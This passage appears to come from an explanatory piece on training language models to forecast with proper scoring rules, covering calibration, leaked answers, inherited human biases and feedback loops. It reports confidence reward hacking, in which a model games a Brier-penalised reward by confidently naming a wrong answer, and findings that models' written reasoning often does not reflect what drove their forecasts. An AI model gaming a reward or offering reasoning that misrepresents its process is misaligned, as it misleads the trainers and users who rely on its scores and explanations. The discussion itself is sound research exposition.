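| Favourite, 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Favourite, 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Favourite, 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rival, 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports experiments in which ordinary training made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it with little or no loss of accuracy.

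The Brier penalty would not work alone, because a model could avoid any penalty by naming someone who isn't running and giving that person a 0% chance, while an honest 60% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) called this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on real datasets. They also proved that the combined reward prevents it only if the Brier penalty counts no more than the reward for being right. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 20% chance scores 0.20 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer scores zero. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer always scores better than an honest one that is sufficiently unlikely. The problem doesn't arise in *Future-as-Label*, where the question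 fixes the event and the model only supplies its probability.

Even the combined reward increases little when a model finds a better answer to a hard question. Improving an answer's chance of being right from 2% to 10% raises the expected reward, p², by less than 0.01. This probably explains why Chandak and colleagues found that the combined reward discouraged exploration on hard questions. They added a second reward for accuracy, which increases the gain from the same improvement to almost 0.09.

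### Five proper scoring rules, five sets of errors

All proper scoring rules make the honest forecast the best one, but they penalise mistakes differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. Turtel and others at Lightning Rod Labs worked with Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, whose work on human forecasters appears earlier. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, once under each rule, and tested it on 965 others. In the table, ranking is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

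| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |

Training improved calibration much more than it improved the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did. Training on outcomes seems to have corrected a general tendency to overestimate how likely events were. The training given to human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project barely changed that tendency.

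The scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors at different points on the probability scale. The Brier score penalizes a one-point error equally at every probability, while the log score penalizes it about five times as heavily at 5% as at 50%. The two beta scores let the trainer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on forecasts near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on forecasts near 50%. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for a small error at 5% is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the penalty at 50%, so training gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish a 5% event from a 10% one. That may be why the model trained with Beta(8,8) was the worst calibrated of the trained models.

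Models with nearly equal scores also made different kinds of errors, which Turtel and colleagues separated using Satopää's model of bias, information and noise. The Brier-trained model gained the most information, the log-trained model had the least noise, and the Beta(2,8) model reduced bias the most. The spherical and Beta(8,8) models became noisier than the untrained one. The Brier-trained model might therefore be preferable when many forecasts can be averaged, and the log-trained model when someone must act on a single forecast.

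Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule, so chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers trained the log and Brier versions three times each. Across those runs, the small differences in overall score varied, but the contrast between less noise and more information remained.

### Biases that the training questions may not reveal

Outcome training probably corrects a bias that affects every forecast more reliably than a bias about one subject, because the general bias shows up in thousands of results and the narrow one only in questions on that subject. If 1% of the 7,076 training questions concerned central banks, the model would be trained on about 71 of them, fewer than the 84 results needed to detect a ten-point bias in the earlier example, though it might still learn about central banks from similar questions.

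The choice of questions could also hide a bias. Trainers prefer short deadlines, partly because collecting long-range questions as they resolve can distort the data. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and ten of the events happen each quarter. After three months, ten questions have resolved, all as "yes". A model trained on those ten would learn that such events always happen, although only 40% happen within the year.

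Waiting for every deadline to pass solves this problem but favours questions with short deadlines. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered days or weeks, and those of Afifi and colleagues covered 7 to 90 days. An event with a 3% chance each month has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. If a model learns from short deadlines that little changes, it could badly underestimate the two-year chance. Nobody has shown that these models make this mistake. Chandak and colleagues found that training made their model's long-term forecasts more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

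Training on events from a single period raises a similar concern. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered July 2024 to January 2025. If the model's errors on those 5,120 questions had an average correlation of 0.02, they would be worth about 50 independent results for estimating an overall bias, according to the earlier formula for correlated outcomes. The test questions came from the months immediately after, so they don't show how the model would perform in a very different period. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has learned to expect "yes" 27% of the time, and the true rate rises to 40%. If all its forecasts were then 13 points too low, its Brier score would worsen by 0.017, cancelling most of the gain from training in the scoring-rule experiment.

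### Answers that leak from the future

Chandak and colleagues used one language model to write forecasting questions from news articles and another to check them, but more than 40% of the questions that passed still contained hints of the answer. A model trained with those hints left in became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for clues that real questions don't contain. When the researchers removed the hints but skipped their other quality checks, the model needed three times as much data and computing to perform as well as it did with them.

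*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leak, where the material given to the model contains later information, from one where the model learned the outcome in its original training. The second kind is difficult to rule out for the Qwen3 models. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff, so they tested only on events after its release in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* also used Qwen3, but its test forecasts began in February 2025, so some of the outcomes may have been in the model's original training data. This would also have helped the version without the additional training.

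Filters can remove too much as well as too little. Afifi and colleagues used three: a list of banned websites, a check on publication dates, and a language model that checked each result for signs of later knowledge. In one test question dated June 2026, their trained model had to estimate the chance that President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter blocked both pages the model tried to open, so it reasoned from old articles, as if the 2024 election had not yet happened. It estimated 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

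### Rewarding a lucky forecast

The reasoning behind the Iran forecast was bad, but in training the forecast would have earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1. Chandak and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly to avoid this, because a model with the wrong reasons will still often get a yes-or-no question right but is much less likely to name the next prime minister of Ukraine by luck.

Luck should matter less as the number of questions grows, because honest forecasts get the best average score under a proper scoring rule, provided that the trainer leaves out the division by the standard deviation. But in Levy's coin-flip experiments, models trained on 512 examples with simulated outcomes gave the correct probability only about 65% of the time on average. Models rewarded only for using the right answer format managed about 67.5%, and models trained on the true probabilities managed 75%. Training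 on noisy outcomes was therefore usually worse than training without outcomes. Levy also trained models on resolved real events, and they ended up forecasting 50% for every question. In October 2026 Levy confirmed that these experiments had included the division, which weakens the results. *Future-as-Label*, which used ten times as many questions and left out the division, shows that a model can learn from real outcomes despite the noise.

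A good score doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. They also removed articles one at a time from the smaller model's evidence. In 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. These tests don't show whether outcome training caused the mismatch, but they do mean that the written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned.

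The same researchers partly remedied the overconfidence by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answers would prove right. The classifier's calibration error was 4 points, compared with 9 for the model's stated confidence, so the internal activity contained better information about the model's reliability than its stated confidence did.

### Biases learned from people

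Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human forecasting errors before any training on outcomes begins. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the errors human forecasters had made before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

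| Subject | Models' average error | Earlier human error |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25 points | +25 points |
| Society | +17 | +13 |
| Health | +12 | −2 |
| Economics | +8 | 0 |
| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 |

Five pairs of numbers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Excluding technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, lowers it to 0.55. For questions resolved after ChatGPT appeared, the correlation was −0.28, but chance could easily explain the change.

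People's and models' errors can also look alike because both forecast the same events. If unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both would seem to have overestimated technology, even if neither had copied the other. If each event had an even chance, the share that happened would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Shared events also inflate the average correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between different models' errors. Inherited bias is a plausible explanation for these results, but the study doesn't establish it.

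In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) studied a more specific human bias, the tendency to put too much weight on recent values. They gave Qwen3-32B series of numbers in which each value depended on the previous one to a known degree, and asked it to predict the next values. In series where the last value did not help predict the next, each ten-point increase in the model's forecast went with a result 4.6 points further below that forecast. People make the same error in this task. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers had found that telling a model to be rational did little to reduce a similar bias in share price forecasts.

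Training on about 30,000 examples cut the 4.6 points to 0.7, which was not significantly different from zero. But Gao and colleagues trained the model on the best possible forecast for each series instead of on what happened next. This is closer to giving people task information than to giving them outcome feedback, and it requires already knowing the best forecast.

Nobody knows the correct forecast for share prices, so the researchers trained the model on actual returns. Before training, an extra percentage point of return last month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After training on data from 2001 to 2011, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points in tests covering 2016 to 2024. Training on outcomes therefore stopped the model from projecting recent gains forward. But −0.12 may not have been the right amount for the test period, because the model learned how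 strongly returns tend to reverse from the earlier data.

### Training again on the next round of events

All four forecasting systems were trained on past events that their own forecasts could not have affected. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback after deployment but did not test it, and Xu and colleagues list it as an open problem. Predictions about repeated training must therefore rely on reasoning and on cases such as the airline's booking system.

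If the forecasts influence neither the events nor the choice of questions, further rounds of training should help. Each round adds events from a new period, so the model depends less on the peculiarities of a single year. Trainers would still need to test each version on later events before training on those events.

If many traders used the same model, its forecasts could affect which questions it is later trained on. Suppose the model gives 95% to 100 events, of which 80 will happen, and its users push the market prices to 95%. A filter that accepts only prices between 10% and 90%, like the one Afifi and colleagues used, would exclude all 100 questions, including the 20 misses. The model would never train on the forecasts where it was most overconfident. Choosing some questions without looking at their prices would avoid this.

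Training on market prices instead of outcomes, as Levy did, is riskier when the model's users influence those prices. If they determine 80% of a price and well-informed traders determine the rest, a ten-point bias in the model becomes an eight-point bias in its next target. The bias then shrinks by only a fifth each round, and if everyone follows the model, it doesn't shrink at all. An election result doesn't move towards the model's forecast in this way, so outcomes remain the better target despite their noise.

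Outcomes lose this advantage when a forecast changes the event. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training would then reward the model for a prediction it helped make true. Withholding some forecasts at random, the test suggested earlier for human forecasters, would measure that influence.
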